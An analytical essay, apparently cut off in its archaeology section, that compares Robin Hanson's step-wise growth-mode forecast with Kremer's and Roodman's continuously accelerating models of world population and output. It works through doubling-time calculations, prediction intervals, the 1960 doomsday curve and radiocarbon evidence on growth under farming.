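The economy doubled every 224,000 years for two million years before it began doubling every 909 years. Hanson suggests the faster mode did not start sooner because a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variant with an element of chance, people in a larger economy make more attempts to find a new mode, so they tend to find one at around a certain size. Hanson points to a graph of growth rates against world product that looks roughly like a staircase. On this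 account, each step up marks the size at which a faster mode became possible.

The fitted formulas set no minimum size for a growth mode, so each mode is present from the beginning, however small, and grows at its own rate until it is large enough to notice. As Roodman reads the model, the processes behind every major economic revolution were already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, but took different amounts of time to become measurable.

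If the farming term in the CES fit is extended backwards, it falls to one person's output at around 25,000 BCE, long before the oldest domesticated cereals. At two million BCE it is some 2,200 doublings below that level, a fraction of one person's output with more than 600 zeros after the decimal point. Farming on that scale cannot have existed. Hanson can reply that the exponentials describe each mode only from the time it became possible, and that nothing in the data depends on how they behave earlier. That is a reasonable defence of the curve, but the minimum-scale theory then needs its own evidence, because a good fit to a formula without thresholds does not show that thresholds exist.

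Roodman's deeper complaint is that the formula makes growth depend on the date, whereas a theory should explain how the economy's present state leads to the next. Suppose a plague had halved world product in year 1. Under the minimum-scale theory, the rise of industry would have been delayed while the farming economy recovered, which at 909 years per doubling could have taken most of a millennium. The fitted formula cannot represent this delay, because in it industry overtakes farming in 2020 whatever happens before.

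Roodman had seen no simple set of equations in which growth speeds up in repeated episodes. Economists have models of single transitions, especially the industrial revolution, and Hanson cites several. Adding a minimum scale to such a model could explain why farming began when it did, but not why it made growth 250 times faster or why the speed-up to industry should have been of similar size. Hanson estimates both factors from the fitted curves, and the minimum-scale theory does not require the next speed-up to be similar.

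## From two past speed-ups to the next doubling time

Hanson turns the fitted curves into a forecast by assuming that each new growth mode speeds up growth by a factor drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Past speed-up factors are then samples from that distribution, and each can serve as a guess at the next one. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the result a reasonable best guess but sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed.

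### The forecast of two weeks

In the CES form, the speed-up factor was about 246 from hunting to farming and about 144 from farming to industry. Hanson also uses the step from animal brain size to hunting, a factor of about 152. Dividing industry's 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by each factor gives three estimates of the next doubling time:

- Hunting to farming: 329 / 246 = 1.3 weeks
- Farming to industry: 329 / 144 = 2.3 weeks
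- Brain size to hunting: 329 / 152 = 2.2 weeks (Hanson has 2.1, probably because of rounding)

Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision of the predicted doubling time depends on the CES form. The sum of exponentials, which splits the transition from farming to industry into two smaller steps, gives possible doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, and the longest of these is 80 times the shortest.

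In an example from Hanson, a new growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% of its previous value (for example, from 5% to 5.3%). The year before, the effect is less than 0.4%. If nothing slows the new mode down, the economy grows by a larger factor in the six years to 2047 than it did between two million BCE and 2040.

Growth this fast would give little warning. A sector that makes up a trillionth of the world economy and doubles every 2.3 weeks would match the rest of the economy after 40 doublings, or about 21 months. The absence of any such sector today is therefore only weak evidence against the forecast.

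Hanson also argued that much slower growth would still transform the world within a lifetime. A mode that doubled every two years would last only forty years even if it went through twenty doublings, more than any economic mode so far. Hanson found it suggestive that computer hardware had doubled every one to two years for decades, though that is 25 to 50 times slower than the forecast for the whole economy.

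### When the next mode would arrive

To date the next speed-up, Hanson assumes that the industrial mode will last for about as many doublings as earlier modes did. Doublings can be counted by how much a mode adds to world product beyond what the older modes would have produced alone, or by how many times the mode itself doubles while it is the largest.

| Rule | Dates based on economic modes | Date based on brain growth |
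|---|---|---|
| CES form, growth added to world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES form, doublings while largest | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
| Sum form, growth added to world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |

The three earliest dates had already passed when Hanson published them in 2000, and no new mode had appeared. Growth has slowed since the first of them. Hanson's later paper *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* estimates that the world economy has doubled every 20 years on average since 1961, but only every 24 years since 1980. The other dates are still in the future, so they remain untested.

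The next date is 2032, and few economists expect a new mode by then. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about the American economy. In every group the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. An economy growing at 4.5% doubles in about 15 years, so even that rate would only match the pace Hanson took as normal for industry.

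People in the AI industry expect faster growth, but still far slower than Hanson forecasts. Moll and Imas cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10 to 15% a year, and an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Even a doubling time of one year is 23 to 40 times as long as the 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in Hanson's forecast.

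The later dates also depend on growth that has not happened. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson counted nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make the next transition "already overdue". Brain size doubled 16 times, and if the industrial economy did the same before the next transition, the transition would come around 2075. That date requires six more doublings after 2008, or one about every 11 years. If the economy doubled every 15 years instead, it would reach 16 doublings in 2098, and if it doubled every 24 years, in 2152.

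### Testing the method on industry

The rise of industry is the only past transition that can test a forecast based on an earlier economic transition. Someone in 1700 who knew Hanson's figures for hunting and farming could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by 246, the speed-up from hunting to farming, and predicted a doubling time of 3.7 years for the next mode. The industrial economy's doubling time is usually quoted as about 15 years, and it has been 24 years since 1980, so the forecast would have been four to six times too fast.

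It would still have been much better than assuming no change, which would have been wrong by a factor of about 60. Including the brain factor as a second guess would also have helped, since 909 divided by 152 gives 6.0 years, very near the CES form's 6.3. However, a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11% a year, which the world economy has never come close to sustaining. The 6.0-year guess therefore agrees with a fitted parameter, not with observed growth.

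The same person would have predicted the timing badly. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings. If farming had lasted as many, starting from 4856 BCE, industry would have overtaken it around the year 3235. The CES form dates this transition to 2020, some 1,200 years earlier, and most historians would date the industrial revolution earlier still. An error of only 1.3 doublings is this large in years because each farming doubling took 909 years.

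The gap between 6.3 and 15 years also matters for the forecast of the next mode. A slower industrial economy gives a longer doubling time to start from, and it also shrinks the factor between farming and industry. If the next speed-up equals the last one, the next doubling time is

D² / 909

where D is industry's doubling time in years. Raising D from 6.3 to 15 therefore makes the forecast 5.7 times longer. The table repeats the calculation with 15 years and with Hanson's more recent figure of 24.

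| Industry's doubling time | Farming-to-industry factor | Next doubling time, using that factor | Using hunting to farming (246) | Using brain size to hunting (152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years | 144 | 2.3 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 15 years | 61 | 13 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 24 years | 38 | 33 weeks | 5.1 weeks | 8.2 weeks |

All of these forecasts would still mean explosive growth, but they no longer agree closely, as those in the first row do. With a doubling time of 24 years, the longest forecast is more than six times the shortest. The first-row estimates agreed because the CES form fitted industry with a growth rate that the economy has not reached.

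### How little two cases can support

Even if both economic factors were exactly right, two cases say very little about a third. Statisticians express this with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a stated probability. Because the factors multiply growth, the calculation uses their natural logarithms. It treats them as independent draws from one normal distribution, which is close to what Hanson assumes:

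m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the mean of the logarithms, s their standard deviation and n the number of past factors. The multiplier t accounts for s being an estimate. For a 95% interval, t is 12.7 with two factors and 4.3 with three.

The logarithms of 246 and 144 are 5.51 and 4.97, so m is 5.24 and s is 0.38. The interval runs from −0.65 to 11.13, which corresponds to a speed-up factor between 0.52 and about 68,000. Growth would roughly halve at the lower end, and the economy would double every 49 minutes at the upper end.

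| Factors used | Industry's doubling time | 95% interval for the next factor | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two economic | 6.3 years | 0.52 to 68,000 | 49 minutes to 12 years |
| Two economic and brain size | 6.3 years | 40 to 760 | 3 days to 8 weeks |
| Two economic | 15 years | 0.00002 to 620 million | under a second to 620,000 years |
| Two economic and brain size | 15 years | 4 to 4,500 | 29 hours to 4 years |

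The extreme ends of the range are not serious predictions. The calculation produces them because it has only two cases, so it has to infer the whole spread of possible factors from a single difference, and two numbers from a wide distribution can easily fall close together by chance. A less demanding 90% interval would narrow the first row to between 10 and 3,500, which includes only speed-ups. A forecaster can reasonably narrow the range further with knowledge of physics or of how fast factories can be built, but most of the precision then comes from that knowledge rather than from the two transitions.

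Including brain size narrows the interval enormously, but it measures the largest brain of any animal rather than an economy's output, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. If an animal's useful abilities grew with the square of its brain size, they would have doubled every 17 million years instead of every 34 million, and the factor would be 76 instead of 152. If relative brain size, which doubled every 50 million years, were the right measure, the factor would be 223. Without brain size, the two economic factors are not enough to rule out a slowdown at the 95% level.

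The calculation also treats the factor of 246 as known, although some archaeological evidence points to a far smaller speed-up under farming.

### Which transitions count

A forecast from past transitions also depends on which events count as transitions. Hanson counts only those that lastingly changed the growth rate of the whole economy. Many processes grow faster than the economy for a while, but almost all slow down as its size limits them. Hanson leaves out fire, writing, computers and plastics because growth continued at about the same rate after each of them.

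The data cannot show whether this is true for the early cases. Hanson's series has only two points before 10,000 BCE, so it could not reveal even a large change in growth after people learned to use fire. Writing came in the middle of the farming era, where the population figures are largely guesswork. A moderate change in the growth rate after an invention could also look much like the long fluctuations that Hanson treats as noise.

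Hanson notes that economists had already modelled the move to cities as a transition between growth rates. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about an economy run by computer copies of human brains, describes the earlier eras more fully but keeps the same three. Its introduction says that cities seem to have existed before farming and may have helped start it. The share of people living in them then grew throughout the farming era, and Rome seems in many ways to have begun an industrial revolution that failed. This makes cities hard to place as a separate mode, but also makes the farming era look less like a single steady process.

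The scientific revolution could be a separate growth mode or the real beginning of the industrial one. Scientific journals and societies doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750, half the pace at which journals grew later. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. Hanson doesn't count science as a separate mode because he treats it as a possible driver of industrial growth.

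Adding even one transition changes the forecast a great deal. Suppose the 144-fold speed-up from farming to industry happened in two equal steps, with science or cities as the mode in between. Each step would then be a factor of 12, and another step of that size would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to about six months instead of two weeks. The four-term sum has an extra mode of this kind, which is why its forecasts extend to four years.

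Earlier eras can also be added to the list. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson suggested that there might have been five eras, with the growth of the universe before the growth of brains. A reader of Hanson's blog post about the article replied that there might have been just one such transition, the evolution of humans, because it allowed people to pass on ideas in words as well as traits in DNA, and that AI might be the second. On that view, farming and industry are of little use for predicting AI's effect on growth, and no earlier growth factor is available for a forecast.

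Hanson later gave a reason for choosing these eras in The Age of Em, which links each growth mode to a faster way of spreading innovations. Early humans could copy one another's behaviour instead of waiting for genes to change. Farmers stayed in one place and built longer trade networks, and in the industrial era specialists exchanged ideas through networks such as scientific societies. Combined with a minimum economic scale for each method, this gives a theory of why growth should come in steps. But writing and printing also spread innovations faster, and Hanson counts neither as a new mode. The next mode fits the theory less well, because Hanson expects its growth to come less from innovation than from making more copies of workers.

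With only three eras, it is also easy to find patterns. The Age of Em points out that community size in each era was roughly the square of that in the era before: bands of 20 to 50 foragers, villages of 500 to 2,000 farmers, and cities of 100,000 to 10 million people. If this pattern held, communities in the next era would have about a trillion members. The eras also contained broadly similar numbers of people, with about 20 billion births since 1750 and 50 to 100 billion in the farming era. Some of these patterns may have a cause, but we would expect others by chance.

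### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson's forecast of the next doubling time became shorter in the first two years and then changed little. In his June 1998 email *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years, beginning within about 50 years. The four-year upper end matches the slowest forecast from the sum of exponentials. By March 2000, the abstract he sent to a mailing list in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* gave the doubling time in "weeks, not years" and allowed a century for the transition.

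The forecast date also depended on the method. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), published in the same month as the 1998 email, based its forecast on the supply and demand for investment. In this model, growth is slow while people's impatience limits how much they invest, and fast once the only limit on investment is the world's total wealth. Historical trends put the switch about a century and a half away, three times as far off as in the email.

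Hanson kept using both estimates of industry's doubling time. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, quotes him as saying that the economy doubles every fifteen years but that its doubling time is slowly approaching six. The 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum used only the fifteen-year figure. The published version uses the words "I expect" to predict a discontinuity more dramatic than the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson found this a little too bold, and noted that the last draft had said only that one "may follow" and be just as dramatic.

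Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) makes the same argument from three ages and arrives at a doubling time of a month or less, after a transition of under a decade. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economy doubles every few weeks or months, after a transition of about five years. The new era might last only a year or two, and in the era after it the economy might double in hours. Hanson calls these "clearly fantastic predictions" that rest on "poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points". By then the forecast also had a second basis, the time that today's factories would need to produce their own mass in new equipment. This estimate does not depend on farming, so it can support the forecast even if the historical pattern fails.

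Hanson's emphasis changed most in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, written around 2023, judging by its arithmetic. Hanson argues that innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the economy. He says world population will probably peak in about thirty years and then fall, shrinking the economy and nearly stopping innovation, plausibly for many centuries. He thinks only cheap human-level AI could prevent this, and that building it in time will be "quite a challenge".

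The post estimates how much innovation remains before the pause. Suppose that an economy stops growing and halves every H years. Its total output over the rest of time is finite, and an economy that kept doubling every D years would produce the same amount in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years. With D at 23.9 and H at 60, T is 43 years. Adding the thirty years of growth before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the usual pace. If the economy halved every 30 years instead, the total would be 58, and if every 120 years, 92.

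Hanson does not withdraw the earlier forecast in the post, since he still expects the economy to keep growing if AI arrives soon enough. But the 1998 paper predicted a new mode if the historical pattern continued, whereas he now expects a long decline that a new technology might or might not prevent. Forecasters can also extend trends other than growth modes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that AI had automated only a very small part of the economy. They said Hanson likes to extend that trend, which would put full automation centuries away. They reject that conclusion and expect AI to have large effects much sooner.

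## The rival account of one continuously accelerating curve

In Hanson's model, growth speeds up only when a new mode takes over. In the main rival account, growth speeds up continuously, without separate modes, because more people produce more ideas and more ideas make it possible to support more people.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer derives this feedback from three assumptions.

The first is that more people have more ideas. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions. Everyone can then use them, since a better plough costs no more to invent if a million farmers copy it than if a hundred do. So the level of technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to population, P:

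growth rate of A = g × P

where g measures how inventive each person is.

The second is that ideas raise output. With a fixed amount of land, output is A × P^(1−λ) and income per person is A / P^λ. The exponent λ, land's share of output, measures how much crowding lowers income.

The third is the Malthusian condition, which keeps returning income per person to the same level. P^λ must therefore rise in proportion to A, so population grows 1/λ times as fast as technology. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

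Together the three assumptions give

growth rate of P = (g/λ) × P

A population of 10 million therefore has twice the growth rate of one of 5 million. This is superexponential growth with a scale effect, B, of 1. If technology improved at a constant rate however many people there were, population would grow exponentially and B would be zero.

B can also lie between these values. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, each one raises technology by a smaller percentage than the last. With land's share at one-third, B then falls to two-thirds, and growth still speeds up as population rises. B would be lower if people in large populations often duplicated one another's work, and higher if living close together made them more inventive.

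### Why the curve reaches infinity

For any quantity y that grows this way, whether population or world product, the equation is

(dy/dt)/y = s·y^B

To solve it, put everything that contains y on one side:

y^(−1−B) dy = s dt

Integrating from a starting size y₀ gives

(y₀^(−B) − y^(−B)) / B = s·t

and rearranging gives

y = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The expression in brackets shrinks by the same amount every year. If B is above zero, it reaches zero at a definite date, and because the formula raises it to a negative power, y becomes infinite on that date. The starting growth rate r equals s·y₀^B, so the waiting time simplifies to

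years to infinity = 1 / (B × r)

An economy growing at 3% a year with a B of 0.55 would reach infinite output in about 61 years. With a B of 0.05 it would take 667 years, so a weak scale effect only delays the date. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, or 68% as long if B is 0.55.

### The doomsday date of 13 November 2026

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, fitted this curve to world population. They began with fruit flies in a milk bottle, which multiply more slowly as the bottle fills because they compete for food. The engineers thought that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger human population might be better at overcoming its environment and so might grow faster.

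They collected 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out those that seemed to copy others. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is population and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of 1.01, almost exactly what the simple feedback predicts. The typical error was about 7%. On this curve the next doubling always takes about half the time remaining, and population becomes infinite late in 2026, give or take five and a half years.

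The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). Von Foerster's paper proposed holding population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that von Foerster never expected the doomsday and thought that some limit or control would keep population within bounds.

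The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The table compares the curve with the population figures that Roodman uses.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth to the next date, curve | Yearly growth to the next date, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
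| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 8.4% | 1.1% |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | – | – |

Accounts differ about when population left the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the divergence within a few years of 1960. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the evidence of divergence to the late 1970s, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation was fairly accurate until about 1993. The last two dates are compatible. Population growth peaked in 1968 and fell below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, but population was still above the curve, so it did not drop below it until about 1993.

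The fit provides little evidence about the start of farming, because its data begin thousands of years later. Extending the curve back to 5000 BCE gives a population of 28 million, more than five times the usual estimate.

### Why falling fertility broke the feedback

Women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts today's birth rate at roughly half that of 1960, about the cut that the doomsday paper called for. Cohen's explanation is that the doomsday paper did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

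Kremer's model explains why the feedback between population and technology might itself slow population growth. People can have only so many children, which limits how fast population can grow, but technology improves faster and faster as population grows. Eventually technology outpaces population, and income per person starts to rise. Extra income means more surviving children when incomes are low, but tends to mean fewer when incomes are high, because parents' time becomes more valuable, women's pay rises relative to men's, and families spend more on educating each child. Population growth therefore slows once average income is high enough.

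This breaks only the last link of the feedback loop, from output to population. More people may still produce more ideas, and ideas still raise output, so income growth can continue for some time. But if the number of inventors stops growing, the original reason for acceleration disappears. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms the past acceleration and projects that world population will peak and then decline.

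### Kremer's estimate of the scale effect

The doomsday paper covered two thousand years, and Kremer extended the test to a million. Over the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. When he estimated the exponent B from the data, he got 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. Estimates from other versions, which ended in 1960 or gave short and long periods equal weight, ranged from 0.91 to 1.43. He advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt" because quite different exponents fitted the data almost equally well.

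Population growth was already accelerating before the industrial era. In Kremer's figures, the doubling time of population fell from about 1,850 years in the period before year 1 to 950 years between year 1 and 1600.

These figures are largely guesswork, but Kremer argues that random errors would make acceleration harder to find. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, and a small population appears to go with rapid growth. He adds that any figures McEvedy and Jones had filled in by assuming exponential growth would count against his model. This second defence is weaker, because their account of prehistory has population doubling faster and faster after 5000 BCE. If they assumed that acceleration, Kremer's test would detect it whether or not it happened.

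### Regions cut off after the ice age

Kremer's other test avoids most of this problem because it compares places instead of dates. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. The people in these regions had similar technology at first but could no longer share inventions. If larger populations invent more, the regions with the most land should have advanced fastest, because they had the most people.

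By 1500 the regions' level of technology followed the order of their land area, as the model predicts. The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians, on an island slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked Australian tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the five regions would have a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order.

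Kremer also used the model to predict population densities. He assumed every region started with the same density and chose the feedback strength that made the model match the Old World's actual density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
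| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model predicts population density well for Australia and Tasmania, but its prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density. It also requires feedback about six times as strong as Kremer estimated from world population. With feedback that strong, the Old World's population would have become infinite in the 1570s, about seventy years after the date of the comparison.

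The ranking is better evidence than the densities, though it has other possible explanations. A larger landmass is also likely to have more wild species worth domesticating and a wider range of climates, so it could get ahead even if population had no effect on invention. Five regions are too few to separate these causes.

In this account, farming is one of the inventions that larger populations tend to make sooner. Like any other improvement, it raises A, and the growth that follows is part of the same feedback.

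### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman wrote the most developed version of this account in 2020 and reposted the paper as a preprint in May 2026. It models world product instead of population, because he considers output a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. It also makes history partly random. In simplified form, the equation is

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

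Y is world product and s·Y^B is the feedback. The constant δ allows for steady gains or losses that do not depend on size, such as people forgetting what they know.

The shocks have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because a smaller economy invents less.

The model is a stochastic differential equation, in which shocks arrive continuously and combine with the feedback. Roodman chose the form of the shocks so that substituting X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that economists already use in finance and can solve exactly. This lets the model handle data points spaced anywhere from ten to 5,000 years apart. But B then affects both the trend and the size of the shocks, so the model may misjudge how random history has been.

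Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the data.

| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |

He mildly prefers the last row, in which the standard error is 0.05 for B and 8 years for the explosion date. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when ideas may have spread quite differently. Using one figure per decade reduces the influence of booms and recessions, which soon reverse and make the scale effect look weaker than it is. *A Compact Mathematical Model* gives a similar result, with a curve for world output from year 1 to 1973 that corresponds to a B of 0.5.

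Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, yet when his model starts from world product in 2019, the chance that the economy never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. When it starts from 10,000 BCE, different runs explode thousands of years apart, and actual world product stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories.

With the longer data, in the first row of the table, an economy that starts at the level of a million BCE has a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests that either humanity was very lucky or the model leaves out something important. He thinks it surely does leave things out, since one equation cannot describe how income and population keep each other in balance.

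His statistical tests clearly reject a single constant growth rate since 10,000 BCE. This is evidence against plain exponential growth but not against Hanson's model, in which growth also speeds up.

Estimates of B vary with the method as well as the data. When Roodman applied his model to population alone, B was 0.56, about half of Kremer's main estimate, and the median explosion date moved to 2175.

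### Where the model goes wrong

Roodman tested the model by comparing each figure for world product with predictions based only on earlier data. If the model were right, the figures would be as likely to fall above the predictions as below them, with no long runs either way. He found two long runs. World product in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than the model predicted. Since 1990, growth has been slower than predicted.

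The fitted equation's recent error matters most for the forecast. For a world economy the size it was in 2019, the equation implies growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was 2.9%. If B is 0.55 and growth starts from the actual rate, the predicted date of infinite output moves from 2047 to around 2080.

The projected date has also moved later with new data. Using data only up to 2000, Roodman got a median explosion year of 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047.

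### Why Roodman reads infinity as instability

Roodman asks why equations that fit the past reasonably well imply that world product will become infinite. He doesn't expect this to happen, because nothing physical becomes infinite.

In the standard growth model, which the economist Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, economies settle into steady growth. They do so because the model assumes that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman removed this assumption and let output feed back into everything that produces it. Roodman illustrates the result with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output:

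1. In the first generation, the economy reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4.
2. In the second generation, the economy has four times as much to reinvest. Each input gains four units instead of one and goes from 2 to 6. Inputs have tripled, so output rises by a factor of 3 × 3, from 4 to 36.

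Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. With losses added, such an economy can also shrink. Roodman simulated two economies that differed only in their starting stocks of technology, capital and skills. The one with stocks of 0.03117 stagnated for millennia and then grew explosively around 1800, while the one with stocks of 0.03107 stayed poor. Under plausible assumptions, models of this kind almost never produce steady growth.

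The prediction of infinite output also depends on simplifications that would fail before the economy got there. The equations assume that innovations spread instantly, that people do not change how much they invest or consume as conditions change, and that energy and natural resources set no limit. When Roodman added a stock of natural resources that production uses up, output exploded and then collapsed to zero.

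He concludes that the infinities show "that the human project is intrinsically unstable". Output could rise enormously, most plausibly through AI, or fall sharply, and a forecast of steady 2 to 3% growth understates both possibilities.

One objection to this account is that growth in rich countries has been stable for two centuries. Roodman replies that economists have no simple theory to explain that stability. Steady population growth might explain it by producing steady growth in ideas, but population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. He therefore thinks the stability might be temporary, though he accepts that it might last.

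Instability is a more modest conclusion than an explosion in 2047, but it still depends on output feeding back into every input. Falling fertility has already weakened one of those feedbacks, and the model Roodman fitted to world product cannot represent this.

### Farming as part of the trend

World product since 10,000 BCE lies close to a straight line when plotted against the years remaining until 2047, with both on logarithmic scales. Roodman writes that the farming and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". The table shows how large these are, and its last column gives roughly how long the model would take to produce the same growth, based on his preferred estimates.

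| Period | Growth in world product | Actual years | Years in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 1.3-fold | 5,000 | 1,600 |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 39-fold | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 to 1500 | 3.5-fold | 1,500 | 630 |
| 1500 to 1820 | 2.7-fold | 320 | 270 |
| 1820 to 1950 | 7-fold | 130 | 240 |
| 1950 to 2019 | 14-fold | 69 | 93 |

World product grew more slowly than Roodman's model predicts for the first 5,000 years, then almost twice as fast, and then more slowly than predicted again until 1500. Hanson treats the fast period as the start of a new growth mode, while Roodman treats it as a run of good luck around a trend. The gaps are large when measured in years, but they are factors of two or three, far smaller than the 250-fold speed-up in Hanson's model.

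A forecast based on this curve relies only on a general tendency for larger economies to grow faster. It does not need to treat farming as a separate event or assume that a third revolution would resemble the first two. Because it does not use the speed-up factor, it also depends much less on whether the farming era began in 10,000 BCE or 5000 BCE, a choice that nearly doubles Hanson's factor.

The forecast still uses the same doubtful figures. Of the 36 values of world product in Roodman's preferred series, 21 are for dates before 1500, though he gives the oldest ones less weight. These early values affect the estimate of B, which in turn affects the forecast date.

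In Hanson's next mode the growth rate levels off at a new doubling time, but on the curve it keeps rising, so no single doubling time describes what comes next. With a B of 0.55, growth would pass 30% a year about six years before the curve reaches infinity, and the economy would be doubling every two weeks about five weeks before that date. Long before then, something other than a growing human population, such as AI, would have to keep the feedback going.

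## Archaeological, skeletal and genetic evidence on growth under farming

Hanson and Roodman fit their curves to much the same guesses about world population, so neither fit can show whether growth sped up when people began to farm. Regional evidence is a better test. Archaeologists can estimate how a region's population changed by dating the remains people left behind and by measuring the share of young people in cemeteries. Geneticists can look for traces of past growth in the DNA of people alive today. Much of this evidence links farming to a rise in population, but it is far less clear whether growth stayed faster afterwards.

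### From radiocarbon dates to a population curve

More people light more fires and throw away more bones, so the number of dated finds from a period is a rough guide to relative population size. Archaeologists can infer from it that a population doubled between two dates, but not how many people there were.

The dates come from carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that living things absorb and that decays at a known rate after they die. Three steps turn the measurements into a population curve:

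1. **Calibration.** The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied, so a measured age does not correspond directly to a calendar date. A calibration curve converts each measurement, with its error, into a probability distribution over calendar years.
2. **Summing.** Adding up the distributions for all the finds gives a curve that is high in periods to which many finds probably belong.
3. **Correction for lost material.** Older remains have had longer to rot or wash away, so the summed curve would rise towards the present even if population had stayed the same. Researchers divide it by an estimate of how much material survives from each date.

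A common formula for the third step assumes the surviving amount is proportional to (t + 2,176)^−1.39, where t is the age in years. By this formula, a constant population would leave 42% as many datable finds from 13,000 years ago as from 6,000 years ago. If population grew exponentially, the logarithm of the corrected curve is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

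Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, used this method to compare foragers with farmers. They summed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, after dropping 86 with measurement errors above 300 years. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, when people there lived by foraging, the population grew by 0.041% a year. At that rate it doubled about every 1,700 years and rose roughly 18-fold over the period.

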